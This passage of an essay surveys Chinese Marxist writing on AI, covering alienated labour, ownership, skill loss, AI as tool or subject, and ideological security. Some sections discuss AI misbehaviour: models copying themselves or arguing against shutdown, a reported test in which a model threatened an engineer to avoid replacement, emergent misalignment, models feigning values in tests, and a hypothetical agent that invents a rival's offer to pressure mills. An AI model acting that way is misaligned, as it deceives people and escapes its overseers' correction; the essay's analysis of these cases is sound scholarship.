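Kong's reason why ChatGPT can't end alienation is stranger, because it implies that a model able to improve itself might. By late 2026, AI was already helping to build its successors, writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Yet most people still had to work for wages. This fits Marx's account, in which the worker's position depends on who controls the machine, not on how advanced it is.

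Wang Tian'en (2024) is more hopeful. In *马恩劳动理论的信息科技展开* ("Marx and Engels's theory of labour in the light of information technology"), Wang argues that repetition takes the meaning out of work, so if AI takes over the repetitive part, the remaining work will be creative and people will want to do it for its own sake.

Chinese online shops have already tried a division of this kind. Fan Lulu and Han Jingying (2025), in *中國電商平台客服的人工智能應用研究* ("AI in customer service on Chinese e-commerce platforms"), used interviews, group discussions and participant observation to study how staff and chatbots share the work. They found that chatbots could replace people in routine tasks but handled complicated requests badly, as they did emotional labour, the management of one's own feelings for the customer's benefit. The work left for people is less repetitive, but soothing angry customers to protect a shop's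 ratings is hardly what Marx meant by free activity. The chatbots in the study were weaker than the agents of 2026, so people probably do a smaller share of the work now.

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), by Suqing Wu and colleagues at Zhejiang University, is also discouraging. In four online experiments with 3,562 participants, some people did a writing or brainstorming task with AI and then a different task alone. The AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. When people went back to working alone, their interest fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, though they also felt more in control. The experiments covered single sessions rather than careers, but they suggest a problem for Wang's forecast, because the AI had taken over some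 of the thinking, which is often the interesting part.

In *ChatGPT对实现人民美好生活形成的挑战及其应对策略* ("The challenges that ChatGPT poses to a good life for the people, and how to meet them"), Tan Yong (2024) of Lanzhou University expects alienation to get worse. Tan regards mental production as the clearest example of the free, conscious activity that Marx considered essential to human beings. Only people could do it until the arrival of ChatGPT, which now outperforms many of them at literature reviews and simple programming, and threatens to do so in teaching, editing and law. Tan argues that people can no longer confirm who they are through this work and begin to doubt themselves.

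This argument treats free activity as if it had to be unique to humans. Chess players have been losing to computers since the 1990s, and chess is still a free, conscious activity for the people who enjoy it. A translator who loses to a machine can also keep translating, but perhaps not for a living. That loss is serious because most people have to sell their work, which is Marx's point and doesn't depend on humans being the only species that can translate.

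Wang Weiping and Liao Yangmei (2025), in *ChatGPT 基于马克思科技伦理观的反思* ("Reflections on ChatGPT based on Marx's ethics of science and technology"), hold that technology both alienates people and frees them. They also write that technology itself is alienated under the logic of capital. This makes more sense as a claim about people, whose own powers of invention work against them when capital decides how those powers are used, because a program has no self to be alienated from. The call-centre agent and the senior lawyer show that the same model can both alienate people and free them, but the claim is useful only with a way to predict which effect to expect.

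*审思与扬弃* (roughly, "Reflection and sublation"), a 2026 article on AI as the objectification of human powers, distinguishes objectification from alienation and argues that theorists should abandon the "romantic" critique of alienation. It describes AI's apparent intelligence as a set of computable properties that people gave it, and concludes that AI extends and confirms "the essential power of human beings". The distinction is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A model might confirm the powers of humanity in general while the labeller who helped train it still works to a quota.

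### Would a different owner help?

Xiao states the usual diagnosis most fully. He attributes the new forms of alienation to the capitalist application of digital technology and considers socialist application the fundamental cure. Fan Wenxin likewise thinks that only abolishing capitalist private ownership can turn alienated labour into free labour. In *《1857-1858年经济学手稿》与人工智能的三重审思* ("The *Economic Manuscripts of 1857–58* and three reflections on AI"), Zhao Zelin (2024) draws the political conclusion that China, because it has established public ownership of the means of production, is more likely than a capitalist society to create a better age of AI.

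Some Chinese scholars blame alienation on more than capital. Wang Haiwen and Zhu Yunhao (2024), in *人工智能时代劳动异化的新征候及其规避之径* ("New symptoms of alienated labour in the age of AI and ways to avoid them"), attribute it to the combined logics of capital, technology and discipline. Tan explains it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Tan borrows from Martin Heidegger the idea that modern technology leads people to treat everything, including themselves, as stock to be ordered and used up, and from Herbert Marcuse the idea that technology narrows thought to a single dimension. On either view, the harm would persist under any owner. But when discussing remedies, Tan attributes all of technology's risks to the people who use it and says the state should lead its development. Tan also concedes that China still has wage labour, and with it a conflict between workers and owners of capital, which weakens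 Zhao's conclusion.

Some harms depend on who is in charge. Xiao describes employers who monitor staff through clocking-in systems and location tracking, and message them at all hours. A different owner could stop these practices. Xiao's example of monitoring under socialism is an audit of algorithms for discrimination and addictive design, which would monitor companies rather than their staff, but he doesn't say whether workplace tracking would end. He also blames digital capitalism for *neijuan*, or exhausting and pointless competition. The term became popular in China because so many people recognised the experience in their own lives.

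Skill loss has a different cause. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, comes close to a controlled test of it. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but in an exam taken without it, its users scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised with neither version. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not significantly lower exam scores. Both versions used the same company's model, so the difference comes from the instructions for using it rather than from its ownership or the underlying technology.

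A study of adults found a similar result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. People who asked the assistant for explanations generally did better than those who had it write the code.

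Experts may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an image-recognition system for colonoscopy. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 per cent of those they examined without it afterwards. The study covered 1,443 examinations but was not a randomised trial, and the centres were busier in the later period, which may explain part of the fall.

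People lose skills when they stop practising them, and this would also happen in a publicly owned hospital. Ownership can still affect what kind of AI people get. A company that wants customers to return often has a reason to supply answers rather than hints, but an education ministry that wants high marks on coursework might be tempted to do the same.

A Marxist can reply that the pressure to skip practice comes from the labour market. Students need grades to compete for jobs, and the clerk's employer counts finished assessments. Without wage labour, people would have more time to learn and less reason to take shortcuts. This is plausible, but ending wage labour is a much bigger change than bringing the models into public ownership. Most Chinese universities are public, and their students still compete for jobs. Even someone who writes purely for pleasure might hand the difficult paragraphs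 to a chatbot and slowly get worse at writing them.

Dependence is partly about ownership. If the clerk can no longer write an assessment without a particular company's model, that company has power over the clerk and the insurer. Open weights or a public service would reduce this power, but the clerk still couldn't write an assessment without a model.

Loneliness is harder to assess. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who had spent more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to use it, so the study can't establish whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people used it more. A profit-seeking owner has a motive to build a companion that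 keeps people talking. Public ownership could remove that motive, but it wouldn't provide lonely people with friends.

So the claim that capitalist use causes alienation is well supported for the labeller's quota and the clerk's instructions, but poorly supported for lost skills, which depend more on how people use a model than on who owns it.

### What the word has to leave out

Critics can fairly object that "alienation" has become a name for anything bad about AI. *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究* (2025) ("The multiple alienation of human beings in the age of AI") uses it for the feeling that algorithms control us, for unemployment, for online contact that replaces meeting in person, and for the prospect of a self-conscious superintelligence. These problems have different causes and would need different remedies. *数字时代背景下的劳动异化及其消解路径* (2025) ("Alienated labour in the digital age and ways to overcome it")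 keeps to Marx's four headings but lists the "digitisation" of human nature under one of them, even though putting something in digital form doesn't by itself take it away from anyone.

Some Chinese Marxists object on textual grounds to stretching the concept in this way. Wang Fengming and Wang Shujun, in *"Life Alienation" or "Labor Alienation"?*, criticise an existentialist reading that divides Marx's alienated labour into alienation of labour and alienation of life. They argue that this reading reduces alienation to separation, when the young Marx meant the loss of a human essence. In their account, the mature Marx still used the word to describe particular people in particular circumstances, but no longer to explain history. This later use suits AI well because it lets researchers ask who controls a labeller's work without first settling what is essentially human.

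Alienation could mean that people's own activity, or its product, gives someone else power over them. Objectification, or putting one's work into a product, would not be enough by itself, because a recipe or a trained model may give nobody power over its makers. The definition also excludes harms in which people's own work plays no part, such as injuries from a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Low pay and inequality are injustices, but a worker can be alienated, or not, at any level of pay. *Labor Alienation and Marxist Justice in the AI Era* (2025) lists alienation and unequal distribution as separate problems, which is better than merging them. Tan also discusses anxiety and inequality separately from alienation. Unemployment should be distinguished from alienation too. A translator who loses her job because demand falls has lost her income. If her former employer trained the chatbot that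 replaced her on her translations, she is also competing with a product of her own work, which is much closer to what Marx described.

Attachment is the least obvious thing that the concept of alienation excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with no life outside the family may have an unhealthy relationship with it but isn't alienated from it, because the problem is too little separation. Similarly, someone who talks to a chatbot all day may be alienated from their friends, but not from the chatbot.

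By this standard the labeller is alienated. So is the clerk, to the extent that the employer dictates how to work and uses the clerk's corrections to make the clerk easier to replace. The student who lets a chatbot write her essay misses a chance to learn, which is worrying but not yet alienation. It would become alienation if she and millions of others could no longer write without a model trained on people's writing, and the model's owner used their dependence to set the terms on which they could work.

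## Whether AI is a tool or a subject

When a company uses people's dependence on its model to set the terms on which they work, the company is in charge and the model is its tool. Chinese Marxists often describe AI in this way, but they use the word "tool" to make three different claims:

- AI is only a tool, a product of human labour with no ends of its own. This is about what AI is.
- AI does not act on its own. This is about how it behaves.
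- AI must remain a tool. This is about what people should ensure.

Knowing whether something has ends of its own tells us little about how it will behave. A naval mine that has broken loose from its mooring has none, yet it can sink a ship years after the war is over, with nobody operating it. An employee is a person, but may do nothing without an order. Neither having ends nor acting without orders settles who ought to control something. People who insist that something must remain a tool also think it could become something else.

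Many of the texts do not separate these claims. In one sentence, Wen Xu denies that a large model creates value independently or is technically autonomous, and calls it capital's tool. But in Marx's theory, a factory with no people in it creates no value even if it can run by itself. *审思与扬弃*, the article on AI as the objectification of human powers, opens with the fear that AI is the first technology that can make decisions by itself, but answers only that people gave AI its intelligence.

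A more careful June 2026 text on the Marxism Research Network accepts that intelligent machines have "a certain degree of labor autonomy" and can reorganise production, but maintains that they remain objectified knowledge and that only human labour creates value. This position drops the claim that AI doesn't act on its own without changing Marx's economics.

### The argument from practice

The main Marxist argument that AI is only a tool starts from "practice", Marx's word for the activity in which people change the world. In his 1845 notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, Marx complained that earlier materialists had treated the world as something to look at rather than work on. He later wrote in *Capital* that by changing nature outside them, people also change their own nature. A potter who shapes clay for twenty years makes bowls and also gains a trained hand, a sense of what a good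 bowl is, and obligations to apprentices and customers.

*人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* (2026) ("Can an AI agent be a moral subject?") applies this to agents. A moral subject is a being that can choose between right and wrong and answer for the choice. The argument runs:

- People become able to set aims, choose between values and bear responsibility through bodily, social production, in which they change both the world and themselves.
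- An AI agent's behaviour follows from its algorithms and data, so it has no purposes that it freely set itself.
- The agent also stands outside the social relations of production, in which moral feelings and responsibilities developed over history.
- An AI agent is therefore not a moral subject.

The opening premise describes how people acquired these abilities, but the conclusion requires that there be no other way to acquire them. Birds evolved flight over millions of years, for example, and engineers achieved it by a different route. A defender can reply that responsibility differs from flight because its history is part of what it is. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because the central bank didn't issue it, and an agent that apologised perfectly might be a forgery in the same sense. This reply works fairly well for responsibility but less well for setting aims, which seems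 more like an ability.

The appeal to algorithms and data is the weakest part of the argument. A materialist thinks that human brains obey natural laws too, and Engels, following Hegel, described freedom as insight into necessity, not escape from it. So being bound by necessity can't disqualify the agent as a subject. The difference would have to lie in where its purposes come from.

The article's argument about social relations would be stronger if it rested on the agent's lack of a stake in production. An agent that orders parts and writes to customers is inside the relations of production only in the sense that a machine is. The potter works because she has to eat, but the agent loses nothing if the bowls crack. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, so better models don't refute it. A machine that had to earn the money for its own electricity might be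 a harder case.

A list of human abilities would give Marxists a much weaker test of whether AI is a subject. The Italian Marxist Paolo Virno treated imagination, ethical inclinations and "language games" as activities that show human subjectivity. According to a March 2026 text on the Marxism Research Network, intelligent machines now reproduce these behaviours as "things". This means that either the machines are subjects or the behaviours do not prove subjectivity.

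Some scholars in the schools of Marxism drew a different conclusion from practice. Cheng Haidong and Chen Fan (2022), of the School of Marxism at Northeastern University in Shenyang, published *基于互动构建视角的人工智能体道德实践探究* ("The moral practice of AI agents from the perspective of interaction") five days before ChatGPT's release. They see insurmountable difficulties in judging an agent's moral role by either its inner mind or its outward performance. They argue instead that its moral practice develops gradually through its interactions with social rules, people, ordinary objects, other agents and technical standards. A Marxist who holds that practice made people into subjects needs a reason to rule out in advance that it could do something similar for machines.

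Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), of Beijing Normal University, place AI between tool and subject, as a technological intermediary with moral implications. A speed bump is a simple example. It changes how people drive, as someone decided it should, but people don't give the bump itself moral credit.

*人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* also makes a different argument, that treating an AI agent as a moral subject would produce a new form of alienation. People would hand over their moral judgement and get worse at using it, and blaming the agent would hide who has power. Suppose a bank's agent refuses a shopkeeper a loan because of the district she lives in. If the agent is held responsible, the bank can apologise and withdraw it, while the managers who chose it face no penalty.

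This is a good reason for holding the bank responsible, and it would be nearly as good if the agent had a rich inner life. But it concerns the consequences of treating AI as a subject, so it supports the claim that AI must remain a tool. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), of Fudan's institute of Marxism, similarly mix the question of whether AI is a subject with the question of whether it should be treated as one in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualifications as a subject"). They set out to establish what a subject is, but deny AI subjecthood and dignity by appealing to "the bottom line of humanism", which is a position people have decided to defend.

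*ChatGPT的进化与人的主体性* ("The evolution of ChatGPT and human subjectivity"), by Wang Wei and Liu Dachun (2024), traces how people and GPT models adapted to each other over successive versions. Wang teaches at the Party school of Guizhou province and Liu at Renmin University in Beijing. They attribute much of ChatGPT's success to the collective wisdom that people contributed along the way. The contractors who ranked sample answers are an obvious example. Wang and Liu conclude that people should use generative AI as a productive force, overcome the alienation it causes, and uphold human subjectivity.

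They are right that a model's abilities come from people. But every child also gets its language and most of its knowledge from other people, and still becomes a subject, so the origin of a model's abilities can't show that the model isn't one. They also treat human subjectivity as a fact about how ChatGPT came to work in the analysis, but as something people have to protect in the conclusion.

### The *Qiushi* commentary

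On 15 July 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's leading theoretical journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen Ping mainly criticises the view that algorithms can and should dominate business, social life and the design of institutions, and traces it to a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency.

In the commentary, Wen Ping states plainly what AI is only once, writing that however complex the model, its essence remains materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. Just before this, Wen Ping says Marx saw the machine as a tool that extends human abilities, and advises that it "should not be alienated" into a force that dominates people.

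Wen Ping never denies that AI acts on its own. The opening paragraph describes robots as uniting perception and action. Wen Ping later warns of AI holding the power to decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge how it works. It would be odd to describe a passive instrument as holding that power, even though a company could hide behind one.

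Wen Ping's thesis is that people must keep technology a tool. Wen Ping wants it to "return to its place as a tool", which implies that it has left that place or begun to. The commentary supports this with a distinction from the *Book of Changes* between the Way (*dao*) and the implement (*qi*). People can make full use of an implement when the Way governs it, but if the implement replaces the Way, the Way is lost. Confucius used the same word, *qi*, when he said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function. Wen Ping therefore worries both that implements will rule people and that people will turn into implements.

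The proposed remedies include laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation; ethics reviews from development to use; penalties for companies; and public education about algorithms. AI development should be traceable, explainable and accountable. These standards help people find out what a system did and who is responsible for it. They don't require that anyone be able to stop the system while it is running, although Wen Ping quotes Xi Jinping's call a week earlier for technology that is "safe and controllable".

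Others make the same demand without any theory of what AI is. The state newspaper ran an interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, under the headline *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026). Deng Jia (2025), of the Central Party School, asks in *数字文明主体性的理论审视* ("A theoretical examination of subjectivity in digital civilisation") whether a civilisation would become an empty "shell" if technology replaced humans as the subject. Deng blames the logic of capital and calls for institutions that restore the right relation between people and technology.

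In Deng's question, the subject is whoever is in charge. Marx used the word the same way in *Capital*, where he calls value that keeps expanding through buying and selling an "automatic subject", although value has no thoughts or wishes. For Marx, then, something without a mind could dominate people, so Marxists who prove that AI has no mind have not ruled out that it could take charge.

### Wang Jinlin's new kind of being

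Six months after ChatGPT's release, the Fudan philosopher Wang Jinlin (2023) argued in *"诸神之战":新工具抑或新存在* ("The war of the gods: new tool or new being") that ChatGPT is a new tool but also signals the arrival of a new kind of being. ChatGPT describes itself as a modest helper that can make mistakes, and Wang warns that anyone who fully accepts this description has walked into a trap.

The first is about knowledge. Wang argues that the way people produce knowledge shapes what they are, though they usually think of knowledge as something they produce and then use. A model now generates something that looks like human knowledge from an enormous amount of text. Wang accepts that the model only rearranges existing text, but considers rearrangement on such a scale a new way of producing knowledge, and compares the result, "synthetic knowledge", to synthetic biology. The argument depends little on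 how reliable the answers are, since Wang expected them to improve.

Language matters even more to Wang, who draws on Aristotle's definition of the human being as the animal with *logos* (speech or reason) and on Heidegger's description of language as the house of being. If people adopt phrases that a machine wrote, human language becomes a mixture, and Wang asks whether this might pollute it as edited genes could pollute a gene pool. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues provide some evidence that people are borrowing from machines, though not that this pollutes language. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), they found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks on YouTube more often used "delve" and other words that ChatGPT favours.

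Wang makes the point with a pun on *qi* ("implement"), the word Wen Ping later used. Wang calls nuclear weapons the "great killing implement" and a large language model a "great language implement". Nuclear weapons remain implements, Wang argues, but a large language model may become more than an implement because it draws on the roots of human existence.

The last part concerns objectification. Medieval Christians projected human powers onto God, and modern people took those powers back when they stopped believing in him. People are now projecting thought, perception and decision onto AI. Wang writes that God was only an idea but AI intervenes in the world, so taking the powers back may be harder. Wang expects calculation to become the ruling principle of society and to push aside feeling and moral judgement, as machine spinning displaced hand spinning. Wang thinks even a pause in AI development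 would not reverse this, because it still treats AI as a technical matter.

Writing and printing also changed how people know things, speak and see themselves, yet nobody calls a printing press a new being. Wang could reply that a press only copies sentences, whereas a model composes them. That difference is real, but it doesn't give the model purposes of its own. Wang concedes that the GPT models of the time could be seen as tools built on programs and algorithms, whose creativity did not come from consciousness or will.

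So the "new being" is more a new condition of human life than a new individual, and Wang's argument is compatible with the claim that a model has no ends of its own. The argument is effective against people who say "only a tool" to mean that nothing important about us will change.

Wang Jinlin's later article, "生成式理性" ("Generative rationality", 2025), proposes a kind of rationality that has no subject behind it. On this view, a model can draw inferences and combine concepts through probabilities and learned structure, without consciousness or a body. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Readers saw five answers to each of several philosophical questions, one by Dennett and four by the model, and had to pick out Dennett's.

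Experts picked Dennett's answer 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 20 per cent, so Wang is wrong to report that they did only slightly better than chance. The correct figure still supports Wang's general idea, because GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and experts missed the real Dennett about half the time. If reasoning doesn't need a subject, good reasoning can't prove that there is one, and a system that isn't a subject won't necessarily be harmless or passive.

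### Intentionality and the break between tool and agent

Wu Guolin and Li Xiaofen attribute intentionality and autonomy to large models, which Marxists usually reserve for subjects. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something. A street map has it, because people use the map to refer to streets. Calling a model a subject would require showing that its words are about something to the model itself, not just to the reader. Marx's test for human labour is stricter still, because it requires a purpose as well as a mental picture of the product, such as an architect has when planning a building.

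Wu and Li focus mainly on the human worker combined with the model, which they describe as a union of opposites: passivity and agency, the static and the dynamic, the transfer of value and its creation. Each pair can naturally be read as dividing roles between machine and person. A Marxist who thinks AI is only a tool could accept most of this account if the worker supplies the agency. But if the model supplies some of it too, Wu and Li need an argument that the model has purposes. Xiao Feng's suggestion that a model could become a "new type of subject" faces a similar difficulty.

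Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, argues in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (*Social Sciences in China*, 2025) that the change from tool to agent is a break. Yang disputes the idea that today's AI will become general intelligence and then superintelligence by steadily improving at the same thing. Yang compares AI's development to a rock with three cracks that have not yet split it. One crack is technical and runs between tool and agent. The other two appear when a superintelligence becomes a knower in its own right and when its existence changes what it means for humans to exist.

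Yang finds four conceptions of AI within the view that it is a tool: an unintelligent tool like a hammer, an assistant, something that strengthens human abilities, and something that changes civilisation. Yang also observes that the popular statement that AI plays an assisting role is a claim about how things ought to be, which people mistake for a description. It would be the same mistake to read the *Qiushi* headline as a report that technology is safely under control.

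Yang's evidence for the break includes RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot. RT-2 can work out which object on a table would serve as an improvised hammer, and Yang sees some degree of subjecthood in this. Most tools can't choose other tools, but RT-2 was responding to a person's request for something to hammer with. Yang calls general AI a "quasi-subject", a compromise that describes how the system functions without settling whether it is conscious.

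One test of whether AI is a tool or a subject is how it responds when someone tries to switch it off. Yang imagines that a superintelligence might freeze in fear, copy itself to survive, or try to talk people out of shutting it down. These responses would be strong evidence that the system acts on its own, but weaker evidence that it is a subject, because an agent told to finish a job might copy itself only so that the job gets done.

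The test can also wrongly classify a subject as a tool. Yang thinks the best superintelligence would take humanity as its highest end and switch itself off when asked, as an act of self-sacrifice. From the outside, this would look the same as a tool switching off.

Yang describes the article as philosophical speculation about future possibilities, so it isn't meant to show that existing models are subjects. Its advice is still puzzling, because Yang warns that superintelligence could destroy humanity, yet suggests that people may be able to face it only with unconditional trust, like Abraham's trust in God. Yang and colleagues (2026) develop a more practical proposal, a contract between humans and machines, in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). But a contract normally works because each party has something to lose by breaking it, and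 according to the argument from practice, machines have no such stake.

### Reverse value alignment

Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), of Southeast University in Nanjing, go furthest in giving AI the place of a subject. In *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* ("Rebuilding AI governance in the face of reverse value alignment"), they argue that the alignment of models with human values can reverse, so that people end up aligning themselves with AI. In their view, people overlook this because they believe that humans are the only subjects, that technology is neutral, and that engineers can control whatever they build.

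They begin with a study by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which deserves more attention than they give it. Betley's team trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, which nobody had trained it to say. The result shows that a product of human labour can behave in ways its makers neither intended nor expected, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o wanted anything.

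Sun and Wang describe reverse alignment in three stages. The first is deception, in which a model appears to share human values during tests and companies market it as ethical. People then hand over authority by learning to think and speak in ways that suit the machine. In the last stage, reverse colonisation, whatever a computer can calculate matters more and everything else is marginalised. Sun and Wang compare humans, who remain masters in name, to the master in Hegel's story who comes to depend on his servant. They stress that AI doesn't have to start the process, because people do so themselves.

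The middle stage needs better evidence. Rewording a question for a chatbot shows that someone has adapted to it, but doesn't show that their values have changed. People learned to type keywords into search engines without coming to value keywords. Showing a change in values would require separate evidence, such as a lasting change in what people approve of.

Sun and Wang's remedy is a balance between two subjects, human and AI, who recognise each other. In support, they cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that a model threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced, and infer that AI has begun to see itself as an actor equal to humans. The finding came from a test with a fictional company and emails. It shows that the model could plan a threat when the scenario invited one, but not how the model sees itself.

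They also concede a good deal. AI is at present only a "quasi-subject", and the equality they propose can exist only in the realm of ideas. The practical measures are easier to judge:

- AI would enter the chain of responsibility, where society could supervise, restrict and even punish it.
- Developers would give AI bodies and senses, so that it could learn values from more than the reward scores used in training.
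- Each model would have limits on its lifespan, abilities, resources and influence, including a function that gradually lowers its performance until it stops working.

Punishing a model raises the problem of the bank's agent again, since the company might receive little punishment while the model loses nothing. Giving AI a body would weaken the argument from practice, which relies partly on AI's lack of bodily activity.

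The limits make sense as precautions, and people already put expiry dates on safety equipment such as fire extinguishers. But such limits are hard to reconcile with mutual recognition between equals. Although Sun and Wang write of two subjects, they recommend that humans decide how long AI lasts, how much it can do and how much electricity it gets. Their view of what people should ensure is close to that of *Qiushi*.

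### Six days on one instruction

Suppose the owner of a noodle factory in Wuhan tells an AI agent to cut the cost of flour by a tenth without lowering its quality, and leaves it alone. Over six days the agent reads old invoices, asks forty mills for prices, writes a program to compare them and starts a second agent to negotiate. On the fourth day, its notes indicate that mills lower their prices when they hear of a cheaper rival, so it invents a rival's offer. On the sixth, it signs a contract with a new mill and drops one that has supplied the factory for twelve years.

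The argument from practice holds up better here than one might expect. The agent changed the world and set many smaller aims, and its notes changed how it behaved later. But the owner chose the aim of cheaper flour, and only people have anything at stake. If the factory fails, the owner loses savings and the workers lose wages. A human buyer also takes aims from an employer, but brings others to work, such as getting home for dinner or staying on good terms with the old miller. Nothing the agent did in the six days suggests that it had any aim beyond the job.

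So the claim that AI is only a tool holds for this agent, which has no ends of its own, but not necessarily for every machine that people might build. Wang Jinlin's idea of rationality without a subject describes the agent well, except that Wang thought such rationality could work fully only in constant exchange with people, and here the owner was absent. Sun and Wang's idea of a second subject adds little, since a miller who lost money because of the invented offer would want to sue the factory rather than reach a balance with its software.

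The claim that AI doesn't act on its own is false. The owner neither chose the lie nor knew about it, so the owner didn't act through the agent the way an archer, who picks the target, acts through an arrow. The law may well make the owner pay, but that doesn't show that the agent didn't act. A haulage firm also has to pay for an accident its driver caused. Chinese scholars don't need to defend the claim, and Wang Xingfu already uses AI's degree of autonomy as one of two measures of the AI age.

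The claim that AI must remain a tool still holds, because it never depended on AI being passive, but it becomes harder to satisfy. Wen Ping's standards would let an inspector trace the invented offer, explain it and fine the factory, perhaps the following month. But to keep the agent a tool during the six days, the owner would have to notice the lie on the fourth day and be able to stop the negotiations.

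If an AI agent had interests of its own, keeping it permanently at someone else's disposal would be morally hard to distinguish from slavery. Sun and Wang cite scholars who already want to grant AI moral rights. A Marxist can answer that existing agents have no interests, but Wen Ping wants technology to remain a tool forever, and that answer would fail if someone built a machine that had them.

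## Foreign-trained models as a threat to ideological security

Chinese Marxists who write about ChatGPT often worry that it serves American ends, even if it remains a tool. An American company trained it, mostly on text from outside China, and people who use it may absorb a political outlook along with the answers. These writers call this a threat to ideological security, the Chinese policy term for protecting the Party-state's official values from erosion or rival influence. China's 2015 National Security Law requires the state to keep the leading position in the ideological sphere.

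Marx and Engels mostly used "ideology" critically, to mean ideas that present a ruling class's interests as everyone's. Lenin later wrote of a socialist ideology that workers need, and the Party follows him when it defends its own "mainstream ideology". So an author who calls a chatbot ideological may mean that it hides somebody's interests, or only that it favours the wrong side. The first complaint could apply to any model, Chinese or foreign.

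### From training text to a neutral-sounding answer

Wang Qianyi (2024), of the school of Marxism at Shaanxi University of Technology, gives the shortest account of the mechanism in *Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risk*: the risk originates in data, algorithms make it worse, and it spreads through the model. The question "Is China an autocracy?" can illustrate the three stages.

Liu Weibing, of Fudan's school of Marxism, describes the first stage in detail in *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范* (2024; roughly, "How ideological risk arises in the age of AI and how to prevent it"). People must select, label and clean data before a machine can learn from them, and they do this for a purpose. Under capital that purpose is profit, so in Liu's view the data are biased before training starts. Other authors stress where the text comes from. If people who consider China an autocracy wrote most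 of the text about its political system, a model that learns to continue such text will tend to describe China the same way.

At the second stage, Liu quotes the philosopher Sun Weiping's view that no algorithm is value-neutral and, like Wen Xu, stresses that engineers are employees, so they build in the company's priorities regardless of their own beliefs. A company can also build in its priorities through human feedback, in which raters rank a model's answers. If raters preferred an answer that calls China authoritarian and then credits it with reducing poverty, the model would learn to answer that way. *A Reshaped World*, by scholars at Huaqiao University, draws the political conclusion that whoever sets the algorithms, and so influences their inputs and outputs, holds "discursive power".

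Finally, the answer reaches a user who sees neither the data nor the raters. In *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, Li, Huang and Gu (2024), of China's National University of Defense Technology, list four things that make the infiltration of values through ChatGPT harder to notice: the data it is fed, its displays of weakness, its self-optimisation, and the "linguistic landscape", linguists' term for the language that surrounds people in public. They think the values then become fixed through implicit teaching, divisions within knowledge and a loss of contact with practice. The last is the most Marxist, presumably because people who take their ideas from a chatbot have fewer chances to test them against experience.

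In *The Weapon of the Strong*, Qiu (2025) argues that a chatbot could gain influence by showing weakness, as when it states the date at which its knowledge ends, recommends a lawyer, or begins a sentence with "As an AI". When one user envied DeepSeek's knowledge, it replied that it was only "tamed snow", while humans could find the Milky Way in a lover's clumsy kiss. Qiu argues that such modesty makes users feel superior or even protective, so they stop questioning how the answers frame an issue. He calls the result a hegemony of vulnerability, and lists the infiltration of values among its risks, along with emotional dependence and cultural uniformity.

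The same modesty could have the opposite effect. Qiu writes that a warning about possible errors makes users check what they are told instead of passively accepting it, and he reports no experiment to show which effect is larger. His most striking example comes from a Chinese model, so domestic developers can use this approach too.

Kong and Hou (2024), in *Ideological Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are less pessimistic. They worry about biased algorithms, leaks of private data and the manipulation of opinion, but they also expect generative AI to help the authorities govern ideology by breaking up information monopolies and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. Liu blames algorithms for creating these cocoons, but he is describing recommendation feeds, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The platforms he names (Weibo, WeChat,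 Douyin and Xiaohongshu) are all Chinese, so much of the risk in his article has nothing to do with foreign models.

The first two stages are plausible. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off Americans after training on human feedback. Liu's account of the technology is less reliable. He describes AI's output as logically certain, with a basis for every result and no room for vagueness, but a large model picks words by probability and sometimes invents a source. His claim that people come to equate AI with science is more convincing, since a fluent answer can seem certain when it isn't.

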